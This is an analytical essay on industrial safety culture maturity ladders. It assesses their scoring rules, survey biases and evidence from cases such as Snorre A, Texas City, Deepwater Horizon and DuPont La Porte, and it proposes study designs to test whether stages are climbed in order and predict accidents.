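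*Maturity Analysis of Safety Culture*, a questionnaire from Tampere University in Finland, applies a strict rule to the four levels of each question. Respondents may choose a level only if their organization also meets all the lower ones. This works for employee training because each level can build on the last, from legally required instruction up to training in how to give feedback. It doesn't work for the question about who is responsible for accidents. At the lowest level, managers hold the people directly involved responsible, and at the highest they accept that management is responsible, so an organization can't meet both. The rule needs levels made of requirements, as in the software models, but culture ladders describe their lower stages mostly by an organization's faults.

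The cut-offs between stages cause as much trouble as the rule. Wright and colleagues reproduce three scales for interpreting questionnaire results. A site with 74 percent of the maximum score would be "calculative" on one, "average" on another and "poor" on the third. On their own five-point scale, an average from 3 to 3.49 counts as reactive, although 3 is the midpoint. They reason that a dangerous site needs very high scores. If 30 percent of the staff at a chemical plant say that the operating procedures are impractical, nobody should call the result good. That is sensible, but it means the cut-offs express a view about how safe a plant ought to be and can't be derived from the data.

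The best rule depends on the hazard. The weakest dimension matters most where one failure can destroy the plant, because B's excellent staff training wouldn't stop a badly supervised contractor from welding beside a leaking tank. An average is easier to defend for cuts and falls, but it treats every step on the ladder as the same size. Nobody has shown that moving from pathological to reactive is worth as much as moving from proactive to generative. The simplest solution is to publish the ten scores and leave out the overall stage.

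### A survey before a blowout

In 2003, employees on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea, answered a safety culture survey. On November 28, 2004, the platform's operator, Statoil, lost control of a well. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with the reports of two investigations into the accident.

The well had been difficult from the start. According to Equinor Industriminne, a history site of Equinor (formerly Statoil), the drillers had left a hole in the casing (the steel pipe that lines a well), and Statoil had shut the well down as damaged in December 2003. A year later, when the crew pulled out a length of casing, the suction drew gas from the reservoir into the well, and the gas escaped through a worn section of outer casing and came up through the seabed (Equinor, 2005). It could have ignited, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human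 error cited for Snorre A gas leak*.

Statoil later analysed the causes of the blowout with a Norwegian university research unit. Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) lists the main conclusions: people in the Snorre organization did not work systematically, plan far ahead or understand risky operations well enough; reorganization had left responsibilities unclear; and professional objections and critical questions were not sufficiently welcome.

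The earlier survey's results were very different from what the investigators found. Goncalves Filho and Waterson call the contrast dramatic, and Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe the relationship between the two as inverse. Antonsen concluded that such surveys have little value for predicting accidents.

An accident after a good score would prove little, since accidents also happen in organizations with good safety cultures. The contradiction between the two descriptions is more serious, because they were supposed to be about the same culture. It probably arises partly because a survey collects only what employees know. People who don't understand a risky operation can't report that, and they may honestly answer that they have it under control. Someone who has never raised an objection may also sincerely believe that objections are welcome.

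There are other explanations, though. At least eleven months passed between the survey and the blowout, and Statoil had taken over the field only on January 1, 2003, so the organization may really have become worse. The investigators also knew about the blowout, and people who look for weaknesses after one will find some. The survey may also have been right about part of the platform, since the crew could deserve its good score even if the plan for the well was bad. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform.

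The case is also better evidence about questionnaires than about ladders, because the Snorre survey used five-point scales, not descriptions of stages. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues thought that detailed descriptions might do better, so they repeated the comparison with the helicopter squadron, where a rotor struck a light post a few weeks after their survey. They too concluded that the assessment had little predictive value. These are only two cases, and in both the researchers could study only an organization that happened to have an accident soon after a survey. Still, the cases show that a favorable survey should not reassure anyone about a hazard that the respondents may not understand.

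### Who answers, and what they want to say

Employees also have reasons to rate their organization higher than they think it deserves. Wright and colleagues found that people in workshops rated their organization as proactive but then gave examples of reactive management, which the researchers attributed to a tendency to say what sounds acceptable. Contract workers may have stronger motives. According to the consultant's article *Risk weighted safety culture profiling*, many foreign contract workers on large multinational projects report that everything is fine because they fear losing their jobs and being sent home.

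Survey designers can make it harder for respondents to give flattering answers. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues shuffled the five descriptions for each item and tried to word them so neutrally that nobody could tell which was best. This probably helps with people who tick the top box out of habit, but it won't help with frightened respondents, such as a contractor who can still recognize a complaint about the boss. The survey also took respondents about 40 minutes, and only 31 of the squadron's 76 members returned it.

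Wright and colleagues correct for flattering self-ratings by adjusting them to fit the examples that people gave. The examples are probably better evidence than the scores, but the stage then depends on the assessor's judgment, and a second assessor might adjust the ratings differently. Wright and colleagues also found that observers tend to see formal procedures at work and so rate a site in the middle of the scale, while an analysis of past incidents lowers the rating because it collects bad examples. They recommend combining several methods, but if these disagree in predictable directions, the stage will partly depend on the mix of methods.

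Managers and workers also often differ in their ratings, so the overall result depends on who replies. Suppose a plant has 20 managers, who all rate it 4, and 180 workers, who all rate it 2. If everyone answers, the average is 2.2, which rounds to stage 2. If all the managers but only 27 of the workers (15 percent) answer, the average is 2.85, which rounds to stage 3. Wright and colleagues associate about that response rate with surveys announced only by email. A better response the next year could put the plant back at stage 2, which would look like a decline.

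Wright and colleagues advise that when results differ between roles, they should be presented separately for each role. This requires asking everyone the same questions. The Tampere questionnaire has a longer version for managers and supervisors, so roles can be compared only on the questions that both versions share.

People answering a safety culture survey may not be rating the same thing. Wright and colleagues have seen companies strictly enforce personal safety rules for maintenance workers but tolerate shortcuts in the maintenance itself to keep to schedule. When a question mentions safety, one employee might think of hard hats and another might think of skipped inspections. For BAE Systems, the consultants used two matching questionnaires, one on workplace safety and one on product safety, each with definitions and examples. Any ladder for a refinery should separate personal and process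 safety in the same way.

### A test that would settle it

Researchers could resolve most of these doubts with one study. They would need about 40 sites in the same industry and two teams of assessors, who would visit each site separately. Neither team would see the site's accident record, its earlier ratings or the other team's results. Otherwise hindsight could bias the ratings, as it may have biased DuPont's comparison of its own plants.

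Agreement between the teams would have to be well above chance. If each team puts 60 percent of sites at the calculative stage, 20 percent at the reactive and 20 percent at the proactive, they will agree on 44 percent of sites even if they assign the stages at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the teams agree on 70 percent of sites, kappa is (0.70 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44), or about 0.46, which is moderate at best. Curti and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.62 for their own reviewers' decisions about which articles to screen out. It would be reasonable to expect the same level of agreement from teams that grade refineries.

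After two or three months, different assessors should revisit the sites where nothing important had changed, since the first ones might remember what they wrote. If a third of those sites had moved a stage, a company's move up after a culture program would be weak evidence that its culture had improved.

Testing whether the ratings predict accidents would take longest. The researchers would give the ratings to someone independent, wait several years and compare them with later injuries and, separately, with leaks and other process safety incidents. Forty sites may be too few for this test, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, and researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time. They would also have to choose the scoring rule in advance, whether an average, a strict rule or the most frequent answer. Otherwise, a developer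 could wait for the accidents and report whichever rule predicted them best.

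## Whether organizations move up the stages in order

In 2006, Andrew Hale said the field knew "little or nothing" about whether companies could climb the scale. He also asked how far they should try to go. Nobody had decided whether every company should reach the top or whether it would be enough for most to reach the calculative stage, halfway up. Goncalves Filho and Waterson quote him as saying that studies that follow companies over time were "desperately needed".

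There is some evidence that companies can improve, but very little on whether they have to go through the stages in order. Few researchers have studied this question. Of the 41 publications that Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed, 33 were mainly about developing or adapting a model, and only four were mainly about applying one.

### Shell's program after 2007

Shell was well placed to answer Hale because its Hearts and Minds program, in use since 2004, applied the ladder throughout a multinational company. Hudson reported in 2007 that the upward appraisal had covered 2,830 senior managers, appraised by more than 17,500 people, about six per manager. These figures show wide use, but they don't show whether any Shell site moved up a stage. Hudson thought the results seemed positive and that about 2010 would be the time to judge.

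He also named obstacles to judging the program, including the lack of a control group. Shell would have needed to rate similar sites without the program at the same times as the others. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the program's effect from that of new equipment, new laws or a change of manager. Such a group would have been hard to keep because any site could order the brochures.

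A control group would also help account for regression to the mean. Sites often seek help when they look unusually bad, and some of them look bad by chance. Suppose the correlation between two ratings of the same sites is 0.6 when nothing has changed. A group that first scores 1.5 stages below average will then score about 0.9 below average on the second rating, so it would appear to gain 0.6 of a stage even if the program had no effect.

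Shell does not appear to have published the evaluation that Hudson had in mind for 2010. The Energy Institute, which took over the tools, offers success stories. *Improving safety culture through Hearts and Minds* (King, 2015) estimated that 400 to 500 companies had used the tools to some extent, and described two cases.

The first is Sakhalin Energy, an oil and gas company in Russia's Far East. The Energy Institute's *Case Studies* reports that people on Sakhalin Island often worked at height without fall protection and entered confined spaces without testing for gas. King calls the company's culture in 2004 "diverse but generally reactive". Between 2004 and 2012, deaths fell from 14 to none and road traffic injuries from 60 to none.

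The culture probably changed in some way, but King gives no stage for 2012 or any year in between. The company might have become calculative or proactive, or it might have stayed reactive with much stricter seat belt rules. It also used other methods, including a separate tool for investigating accidents. The figures are counts, so a smaller workforce or the end of dangerous construction work would also have lowered them.

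The second case is a construction project with about 15,000 workers at Shell's petrochemical complex in Singapore. From the start, contractors' supervisors took a course based on Hearts and Minds. The project went 13.5 million working hours without an injury that kept anyone off work, which was then a record for Shell. That is between five and six months of work for 15,000 full-time workers.

This project could have tested whether organizations move through the stages in order, because its workforce was new and had no earlier stage. If the crews had become proactive within months, Hudson would have had to explain how they skipped the calculative stage. But King does not assign the crews a stage at any point in the project.

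King also told his audience that culture "is not a real property" and can't be objectively measured, although he saw practical value in classifying it. That is a reasonable position for someone who publishes discussion tools, and it is close to the argument for the Manchester framework. But if he is right, the Energy Institute can't establish that any of its users have moved up the ladder. The research projects on the institute's page cover learning from incidents, leadership and bias, and none is about movement between stages.

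### A baseline at three coal mines

UK Coal went almost seven years without a fatal accident, then had seven fatal accidents in its deep mines between 2006 and 2009. In 2010 it introduced a new safety management system with twelve standards, along with a five-level maturity model to track how well its mines were applying them. *The Safety Journey* (Foster and Hoult, 2013) describes the first ratings, which teams at the three deep mines gave their own sites in April 2011. Hoult worked for UK Coal.

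This table has four of the twelve standards, with the share of answers at each level:

| Standard | Basic | Reactive | Planned | Proactive | Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements | 0% | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Policy and commitment | 0% | 8% | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| Risk and change management | 0% | 0% | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Emergency procedures | 0% | 0% | 17% | 58% | 25% |

The percentages for all twelve standards are consistent with a total of six groups. The standard on legal requirements had only one question, so the 33 percent at the reactive level would be two groups. A different choice by one group would have moved that standard's figures by 17 percentage points. A second round of ratings could easily have produced a change that large by chance.

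Foster and Hoult write that the company intended to repeat the exercise and look for improvement, but they report no repeat. The closest thing to one comes from a single mine, which managers rated first and groups that included supervisors and operators rated later. Both sets of ratings had much the same strong and weak areas. This similarity is encouraging for the tool's reliability, since different people rated the mine at different times, but it isn't evidence that the mine moved up the stages.

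If the company had repeated the exercise, self-rating would also have made changes in the ratings harder to interpret. People who have spent a year learning what good safety management looks like may judge their mine more harshly than before, so a mine that had improved could seem to have dropped a level. Staff might also overstate progress if they know managers expect to see it.

Foster and Hoult assert that no organization can skip a level, "as with any maturity model", but give no evidence. Their own descriptions of the levels don't support the claim well. At the reactive level, a mine bases its safety goals on the previous year's statistics. At the planned level, it also sets some targets for improving standards or systems, but leaves most of the work to the safety department. At the resilient level, every worker is accountable for specific measures to control risk. A mine manager could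 surely give workers that responsibility without first leaving it to the safety department for a few years.

### The Dutch certification ladder

The Dutch Safety Culture Ladder could produce much better evidence. ProRail, which manages the country's railway network, created it, and the standards body NEN now owns it. Its five steps resemble Hudson's. A company on step 2 improves only after something has gone wrong, while a company on step 5 has built safety into all its processes. According to NEN's *Safety Culture Ladder Manual 5.0* (2023), two independent auditors always assess the company. A company must pass another audit to reach a higher step, so the scheme should accumulate dated, independent ratings of many companies.

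NEN's *Study on impact SCL*, the main study of how the ladder affects companies, used interviews rather than such ratings. Between December 2022 and March 2023, researchers from Delft University of Technology and TenneT, the electricity grid operator, interviewed people responsible for safety at 16 certified companies, mostly in construction and related work, and some board members. Managers were paying more attention to safety, and companies on step 2 wanted to move up. The vast majority said they would keep using the ladder even if no customer required it.

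The researchers, Frank Guldenmund and Frans Geijlvoet, had been skeptical, which makes their favorable verdict more credible. They specified that they had studied impact, not effectiveness. They didn't interview shop-floor workers, who Guldenmund says often see safety differently. The published account doesn't give the companies' steps at two different dates, so it doesn't show whether any company climbed, skipped steps or fell back.

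Companies also have a commercial reason to climb. Large Dutch clients chose the ladder as their way to take safety behavior into account when awarding contracts, according to *Handreiking veiligheid in aanbestedingen* (2022), a guide from PIANOo, the government's center for public procurement. Robert Jan de Boer and Dolf van der Beek write in *Ladder tegen het licht* (2021), an article in the magazine Arbo, that more and more clients exclude suppliers without a minimum score. They also point out that changing a culture takes years, while a supplier may need the certificate for the next tender.

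A supplier in that position will prepare for the audit. De Boer and van der Beek warn that what auditors see on the day may not be typical, and that a single audit can't easily reveal how people deal with exceptions to the rules. They do think, though they cite no measurements, that the ladder generally makes companies more aware of safety, especially those on the lower steps. This gives some support to the claim that companies can climb it.

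Guldenmund and Geijlvoet also think auditors need to be better qualified and audits more uniform, so that the result doesn't depend on which auditor a company chooses. Until then, a company might gain a step by changing auditors. Such errors would partly cancel out in the average climb across enough companies. They are more damaging to a study of order, because one overly high score can make a company appear to have skipped a step.

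The certificates also contain little information about the bottom of the ladder. Step 2 is the lowest step that auditors test for, and a company that fails is automatically placed on step 1, so step 1 includes both indifferent companies and ones that narrowly missed step 2. If a company works on safety for three years before its first audit and is then rated at step 3, nobody has recorded whether it was ever on step 2.

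De Boer and van der Beek list three assumptions behind ladders of this kind: that auditors can reliably determine a company's step, that companies can climb through targeted action, and that safety improves as they climb. They don't list the assumption that companies must take the steps in order. A certification scheme doesn't need it, because a client choosing a contractor cares about the contractor's current step and has little reason to ask how the contractor got there.

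### Programs without a second measurement

These gaps seem to be normal. *Building bridges between safety culture science and practice* (Steijn, van der Beek and Groeneweg, 2024) reports interviews held in 2019 with 11 Dutch experts, six consultants and five scientists. The consultants described assessing a company's culture, finding its weak spots and trying to change them. The scientists usually stopped once they had described the culture, and left the company to decide what to do. None of the 11 mentioned measuring the effects afterwards.

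A few consultants said that clients didn't ask for a follow-up measurement or didn't want to pay for one. The consultants relied mainly on their own impressions and on whether the client thought the change was an improvement. Eleven people from one country are a small sample, and Steijn and colleagues didn't set out to count evaluations. Still, the interviews lasted up to two hours, so measuring effects would probably have come up if it were common.

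Clients are understandably reluctant to pay for a second measurement. By then the company has already paid for the program, and a disappointing result would embarrass the manager who chose it. The result would mainly benefit other companies considering the same program.

Steijn and colleagues also describe a 2022 review of research on safety interventions by Dyreborg and colleagues. The review included only randomized trials, some other controlled designs, and studies that took a series of measurements over time. No study of safety culture as a way to reduce accidents met these criteria. Dyreborg and colleagues covered safety climate instead, and found that leadership programs, goal setting and feedback may improve it. But they thought many of the studies used poor methods, and that it was unclear how a better climate would reduce injuries.

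An empty category in a review means that nobody had tested a culture program well enough for the review to include it, not that such programs fail. The findings about climate don't show whether these programs move organizations up a stage, because climate can improve without the organization changing stage.

Rigorous studies are feasible, at least in small organizations. *Cluster randomized, controlled trial on patient safety improvement in general practice* describes the plan for the Dutch trial of the Manchester grid. The trial found no significant difference in how staff rated their safety culture, but it tested a single workshop, a much smaller effort than Shell's program. A company with 30 similar depots could run the same kind of trial.

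A late first measurement can also hide part of a company's progress. Arboportaal's *Handboek enquete veiligheidsbewustzijn* (2009), a handbook from the Dutch government's website on working conditions, notes that many companies start paying attention to their culture before they take a baseline. Suppose a company starts a campaign in January at an average of 2.0, takes its baseline in June at 2.5, and reaches 3.0 a year later. It will report a gain of half a stage, although it has gained a whole stage since the campaign began. The handbook adds that even repeated measurements are hard to link to particular policies.

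### How an average can create a middle stage

Even reliable evidence that companies move up the stages wouldn't show whether they do so in order, because the way assessors calculate the overall stage can produce an orderly progression by itself.

Suppose a site is rated on ten dimensions, all at stage 2 (reactive). Every three months it moves one of them directly to stage 4 (proactive), so no dimension is ever at stage 3.

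| Dimensions moved to stage 4 | Average | Rounded stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4 |

The site skipped the calculative stage on every dimension, but an assessor who looks only at the rounded average will report that it was calculative for more than a year before it became proactive. Any average that rises gradually from 2 to 4 must pass through 3, so the sequence of overall stages is no evidence for Hudson's argument that a company needs to be calculative before it can be proactive.

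A strict scoring rule has a similar effect. The twenty-year software study by Harter and colleagues is the best record of one organization moving between levels, and it is good evidence that organizations can both climb and slip back. But under the Capability Maturity Model's rule, a company that starts with level 5 practices gets no credit for them until it has also adopted those of the lower levels, so the order in which it reaches the levels comes partly from the rule.

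The advice companies receive can also make them move through the stages in order. Consultants who believe in the ladder tell a reactive company to build its systems first and work on trust later. A company that follows this advice will probably become calculative before it becomes proactive. A study of a hundred such companies would show that the recommended route works, but not whether there is another.

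### What could refute the order

The claim that organizations move up the stages in order has two versions, which need different tests. The stronger version is that skipping a stage is impossible, and a few well-documented skips would refute it. The weaker version is Lardner and colleagues' advice against skipping. To test it, researchers would have to find out what happens to companies that try to skip a stage.

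For the stronger claim, researchers could follow about 60 reactive sites, preferably ones likely to change quickly because they have a new owner or manager. The sites should not be using a maturity ladder. Assessors who don't know the earlier results would rate each dimension every three months for several years, and the researchers would not average the ratings.

Before they start, the researchers would have to define what makes a site calculative and how long a stage must last to count. The definition of calculative has to include the attitudes in Hudson's descriptors as well as the systems, or the claim that sites move up in order is nearly true by definition. Without a minimum duration, a defender of the claim could always say that a site passed through the calculative stage between two visits.

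A single rating can't establish that a site skipped a stage. If assessors rate a site one stage too high 10 percent of the time, then out of 100 sites that really moved from reactive to calculative, about 10 will look as if they went straight to proactive. Requiring two proactive ratings in a row, from different assessors, would reduce this to about one site in 100 if the errors are independent. If five of 60 sites still appeared to go straight from reactive to proactive under this rule, it would be hard to argue that skipping is impossible.

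The opposite result would be less conclusive, because even if 30 sites became proactive and all of them had been calculative first, up to about 10 percent of sites in general might still skip the stage. But I would consider it decent support for the order, and much better support than any available now.

Testing the weaker claim requires an experiment. A large company could take 60 reactive sites and randomly choose 30 to follow the ladder. Those sites would set up systems first, then add near-miss reporting and workers' involvement once the systems were running. The other 30 would start all three at once. If Lardner and colleagues are right, fewer sites in the second group than in the first will be proactive after, say, five years, because more of them will have dropped the new practices or never got them working.

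With 30 sites in each group, the company would have about a two in three chance of detecting a difference as large as 60 percent versus 30 percent. Detecting a smaller difference would require more sites. But every site would get help, so managers would have less reason to object than if a control group got nothing. The result would also be useful to people who don't care about the theory, since a reactive site has to decide whether to delay near-miss reporting until its database is ready.

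## Whether a higher stage means fewer accidents

Most of the evidence that higher stages bring fewer accidents comes from companies that sell culture programs, as DuPont did. Independent studies are rare. Stemn, Bofinger and colleagues (2019) noted in *Examining the relationship between safety culture maturity and safety performance* that little research had linked maturity to accident records, and tried to add to it with a study of gold mines in Ghana.

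### Four mines and one company

Stemn and colleagues asked 828 employees of four large mines to rate their workplace on 13 elements of safety culture, each with five levels. Three elements were about people and ten were about systems. Mines with lower accident rates consistently scored higher, and scores on most elements had a strong negative correlation with the accident rate.

That result fits the ladder, but it comes from only four mines. If culture had nothing to do with accidents, the mines' rankings on culture and safety would still match exactly about once in 24 times. If each mine counts once, a correlation has to be stronger than −0.95 to be statistically significant. As with DuPont's data, the large number of answers doesn't make up for the small number of sites, and accidents may have lowered the ratings rather than poor culture causing the accidents.

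Even a strong correlation between stage and injury rate across hundreds of mines might not justify climbing to the top stage. Suppose the average injury rates at the five stages, from pathological to generative, are 6, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The correlation is then −0.82, but a company at the third stage, calculative, would not lower its injury rate by climbing two more. Researchers therefore need to report the average rate at each stage as well as the correlation.

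Malinowska and Liss (2025) studied one organization over time. After poor ratings, its managers formalized policies, clarified roles, made safety objectives part of bonuses and promotions, and introduced observations of workers' behavior. By 2024, maturity had risen in most dimensions and accidents had fallen. But any one of these changes might have reduced accidents even if the culture had stayed the same. The organization also improved its reporting, which should have increased the number of recorded accidents, so the fall is more convincing. However, bonuses tied to safety could have reduced that number by giving people a reason not to report accidents.

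### A helicopter and a light post

Steijn and colleagues cite the study of the Dutch helicopter squadron as a conflicting result. The squadron took its five-stage survey in September 2013 and had its accident in October. A marshaller, who directs aircraft on the ground, pointed a crew returning from a training mission to a parking spot that they thought was too small. They decided to park on the other side of a helicopter already there. The marshaller left in irritation, and the crew carried on without help. During a 270-degree turn, the rotor blades hit a light post.

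This table compares some of the most common survey answers with what the accident investigators found:

| Subject | Most common answer | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Everyone can judge what is safe and act on it (87%). | The crew refused the parking spot because they thought it unsafe. |
| Rules | Crews are trusted to recognize when a rule may not fit (63%). | The crew gave non-standard radio replies and made a turn without the loadmaster's clearance. |
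| Speaking up | Copilots are encouraged to step in when necessary (53%). | The copilot saw the post but didn't mention it, because it seemed far enough away. |
| Learning | Nothing changes after an incident (39%). | Another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. |

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues concluded that the survey "inversely" predicted the outcome, because features it rated as mature, such as the crew's freedom to decide, were causes of the accident. That conclusion is too strong, since showing an inverse relationship would require data from many squadrons, with more accidents among the highly rated ones. The survey results on learning were also accurate, as the most common answer to one question was a warning.

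The researchers' method of comparison also made the culture in the accident report look worse. They matched each of the investigators' findings to the survey description that fitted it best. They classed both the finding that human attention is limited and the copilot's annoyance at the marshaller as pathological, although a crew at any stage can get distracted. The investigators had also concentrated on the crew, so their report did not cover how commanders behaved or what they rewarded, which would matter a great deal to someone rating the squadron.

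The copilot's silence is more informative. The copilot might have been willing to speak up but misjudged the distance to the post. In that case, the survey could have been right about the culture and still not have helped prevent the accident. A painted line showing how much room the rotor needs might have prevented it.

### Why climate studies don't settle it

There is more research on safety climate. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Zohar that linked climate scores to minor injuries. They also cite a 2007 study by Johnson, which suggests that a better climate makes people behave more safely, though its results are only correlations.

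These findings support the idea that attitudes to safety matter, but they can't be applied to maturity stages. A climate score can rise by any amount, even while the stage stays the same, so a study of climate can't show that moving from calculative to proactive, for example, prevents injuries. A link between climate and minor injuries also provides little evidence about explosions, which often have different causes.

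### How much of an injury count is luck

Suppose employees at a site work 2 million hours a year, about as many as 1,000 full-time employees would, and the site has a recordable injury rate of 1.0. That is an average of 10 injuries a year. If the injuries are independent and nothing at the site changes, it will still have 5 or fewer in about 7 percent of years. A manager who started a culture program just before such a year could report that injuries had halved.

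A company with 20 such sites has about a 75 percent chance of at least one having 5 or fewer injuries in a given year. If the company presents that site as a case study at a conference without mentioning the other 19, the audience can't tell whether the program worked.

Luck can also hide real progress. If a program reduces a site's expected annual injuries from 10 to 8, the site will still have 10 or more in about 28 percent of years, and its managers may wrongly conclude that the program failed. Combining injury counts from several years or similar sites helps with both problems, as long as nobody chooses the years or sites after seeing the figures.

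Major accidents are so rare that a clean record is even weaker evidence that a plant is safe. A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of a major accident each year has a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without one, and a plant with a 1 in 20 chance each year has a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰). Ten clean years are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the safer plant.

If a regulator starts out thinking a plant is equally likely to be either kind, ten clean years should raise its confidence that the plant is the safer kind from 50 percent to only 60 percent. A clean record would have to last about 73 years to be 20 times as likely at the safer kind of plant as at the other. Few plants run that long, and none would do so with the same equipment and staff.

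### Texas City and the flooded tower

BP's Texas City refinery had a very low personal injury rate before the 2005 explosion, according to Brazier's (2007) summary of the official investigation.

The accident happened while operators were restarting a unit. They overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid, which shot out of a vent stack and exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that at 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, while the control system showed 7.9 feet. Several other instruments had failed.

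Wearing gloves and holding the handrail would not have protected operators from that faulty reading. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) likewise observes that large accidents can have many causes that are mostly unrelated to what occupational safety programs address. The panel that BP set up after the Texas City explosion found that injury rates had not predicted process safety performance at any of BP's five US refineries.

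This case is strong evidence against using a low injury rate to judge whether a refinery will explode. It is weaker evidence against a culture ladder, because a low injury rate isn't a stage on one. People at BP also had other warnings. The CSB's report mentions a survey before the explosion and quotes "Texas City kills someone" as a key risk for 2005.

### Deepwater Horizon and a survey that found problems

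The Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when it exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. Energy Voice quotes a statement from Lloyd's Register, an inspection and consulting company, that the rig's owner, Transocean, had commissioned reports on its safety culture and the rig's equipment in November 2009 and March 2010.

The news story *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010) describes a confidential survey of the crew in the weeks before the explosion. Many workers were concerned about safety practices and feared reprisals if they reported mistakes. They thought the company didn't follow its own plans well and that unsafe behavior was common on board. Some thought the equipment had become unreliable because drilling took priority.

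The survey on the Norwegian platform Snorre Alpha missed the weaknesses that investigators later described, but this one found serious problems before the accident. That gives some support to the claim that poor safety cultures have more accidents. To judge how much, researchers would need results from the same survey on rigs that didn't explode. If half of all drilling crews feared reprisals, this crew's answers would still have given managers good reason to act, but they would have been a poor predictor of a blowout.

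The two companies also suggest that a single stage may not describe a whole company. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that BP had developed a robust corporate system for managing risk after Texas City, but that the Macondo well did not benefit from it. Transocean had more rigorous policies than those it applied on the rig. An assessor who visited either headquarters might have rated the company higher than its people at the well deserved.

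The board also found that both companies changed their plans for temporarily closing the well without assessing the hazards. A crew's willingness to report a cut hand doesn't show whether engineers skip that assessment. Yet BP's individual performance plans had no measures of process safety, and Transocean's bonuses gave it too little weight. The companies therefore gave people more reason to watch the injury figures than to question a change to the well plan.

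### La Porte and the missing questions

DuPont's La Porte plant had held its "World Class" rating for about two years when about 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, escaped there on November 15, 2014. The release killed three operators and a shift supervisor.

The CSB traced the accident to a flawed design and inadequate safeguards. Liquid kept collecting in pipes meant for waste gas, so managers told operators to drain it inside the building every day. On the night of the accident, workers cleared a blockage without realizing it, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into the waste gas pipes. Other workers then went to drain the pipes as usual.

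The building's gas detectors sounded an alarm only at 25 parts per million, two and a half times the legal ceiling for workers, and the alarm didn't reach people inside. Operators were used to confirming leaks by smell. Outside auditors had approved the detection system in 2007 because it was in place, without checking whether it would protect people.

The survey couldn't have revealed these problems directly because it had no questions about process safety, but employees' written comments contained warnings. One supervisor wrote that colleagues acted as if "safety rules are suggestions and do not have to be followed". Another employee thought that new process safety initiatives were producing documents and might have made the plant less safe. The plant's managers did nothing to change its process safety culture in response.

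The comments would have been more useful than the score. Four months before the release, a supervisor told a consultant, "we just are not as good as we think we are", and added that people spent more time keeping the number of incidents down and didn't need to report every detail.

The bonus scheme also gave workers a reason to hide injuries. In 2014, each reported injury cut the bonus of everyone in the group by 5 percent, up to 50 percent. The CSB has no proof that anyone hid an injury to protect the bonus, but a low injury count under such a scheme is poor evidence of safety.

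The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2015) acknowledged in a presentation during its La Porte investigation that DuPont had a good record on personal safety. But La Porte was the third DuPont site where the board had investigated a fatal accident since 2010. In 2017 DuPont began to require periodic assessments of process safety culture and added 14 questions on the subject to its survey.

### The reply that they were never at that stage

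Defenders of the ladder can reply that these companies were not at the stage they thought they were. This reply is largely right for La Porte, because a survey with no questions on process safety can't establish that a chemical plant has an excellent process safety culture. At Texas City, BP had mistaken low injury rates for a sign of safety, an inference Hudson doesn't recommend in his ladder. The fear of reprisals on the Deepwater Horizon is what a defender would expect at a low stage.

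But the reply also concedes that a company can pay for a recognized assessment, receive the highest rating and still be badly wrong about its culture. Even if truly generative companies have fewer accidents, managers and regulators gain little from knowing this if they can't tell which companies those are.

Like Hudson's account of reversion, the reply can make the claim impossible to refute. "When we look back, it always was the culture", he told Flight Safety Australia. If every company that has an accident loses its high rating afterwards, no accident can count as evidence against the claim that highly rated companies have fewer of them.

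People looking back on a decision also know how it turned out. Crews could break rules at both the bottom of the squadron's scale, to complete the mission, and the top, because others trusted them to judge when it was safe. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues rated the decision to refuse the cramped parking spot as generative, but it led to a collision with a post. If the helicopter had missed the post, the refusal might have become a model of good judgment.

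The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) harshly criticizes Transocean's safety culture, summing it up in phrases such as "running it until it breaks". The criticism may be accurate, and the investigators had far more time and authority than an ordinary assessor. Antonsen, whom Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues cite, prefers investigators' descriptions to surveys because an organization has a strong motive to find out why an accident happened. But the crew's survey is better evidence for testing the ladder, because the workers answered it before the explosion.

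Finding a poor culture at the site of an accident also means little without a comparison. Suppose investigators find a poor culture after all of 20 major accidents. If equally thorough investigators would find the same at 80 percent of similar plants that had no accident, poor culture is only 1.25 times as common at the plants that had accidents. If they would find it at only 20 percent, it is five times as common, and culture would look much more important.

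Investigators seldom examine plants without accidents as closely as plants that have had them. BP's panel came closest to doing so, because it studied all five of the company's US refineries, not just Texas City. It found "material deficiencies" at all of them, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The other four may also have been in serious danger and been lucky, or many refineries may have such deficiencies and never explode.

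### Testing the claim without hindsight

Researchers can test whether plants at higher stages have fewer accidents if they use only ratings made before the accidents. The simplest method is to rate many plants and then count their accidents, but major accidents are too rare for this to be practical. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 in 100 at calculative plants and 1 in 200 at proactive ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to follow about 450 plants at each stage for ten years. Halving the risk of a major accident would be well worthwhile, but few industries have enough similar plants to detect the difference.

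Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying past accidents. They would choose plants that had a major accident and similar plants that didn't, and collect surveys, audits and meeting minutes from the years before the accidents. Someone else would remove names, dates and anything else that gave away the outcome. Assessors would then place each plant on the ladder without knowing which ones had an accident.

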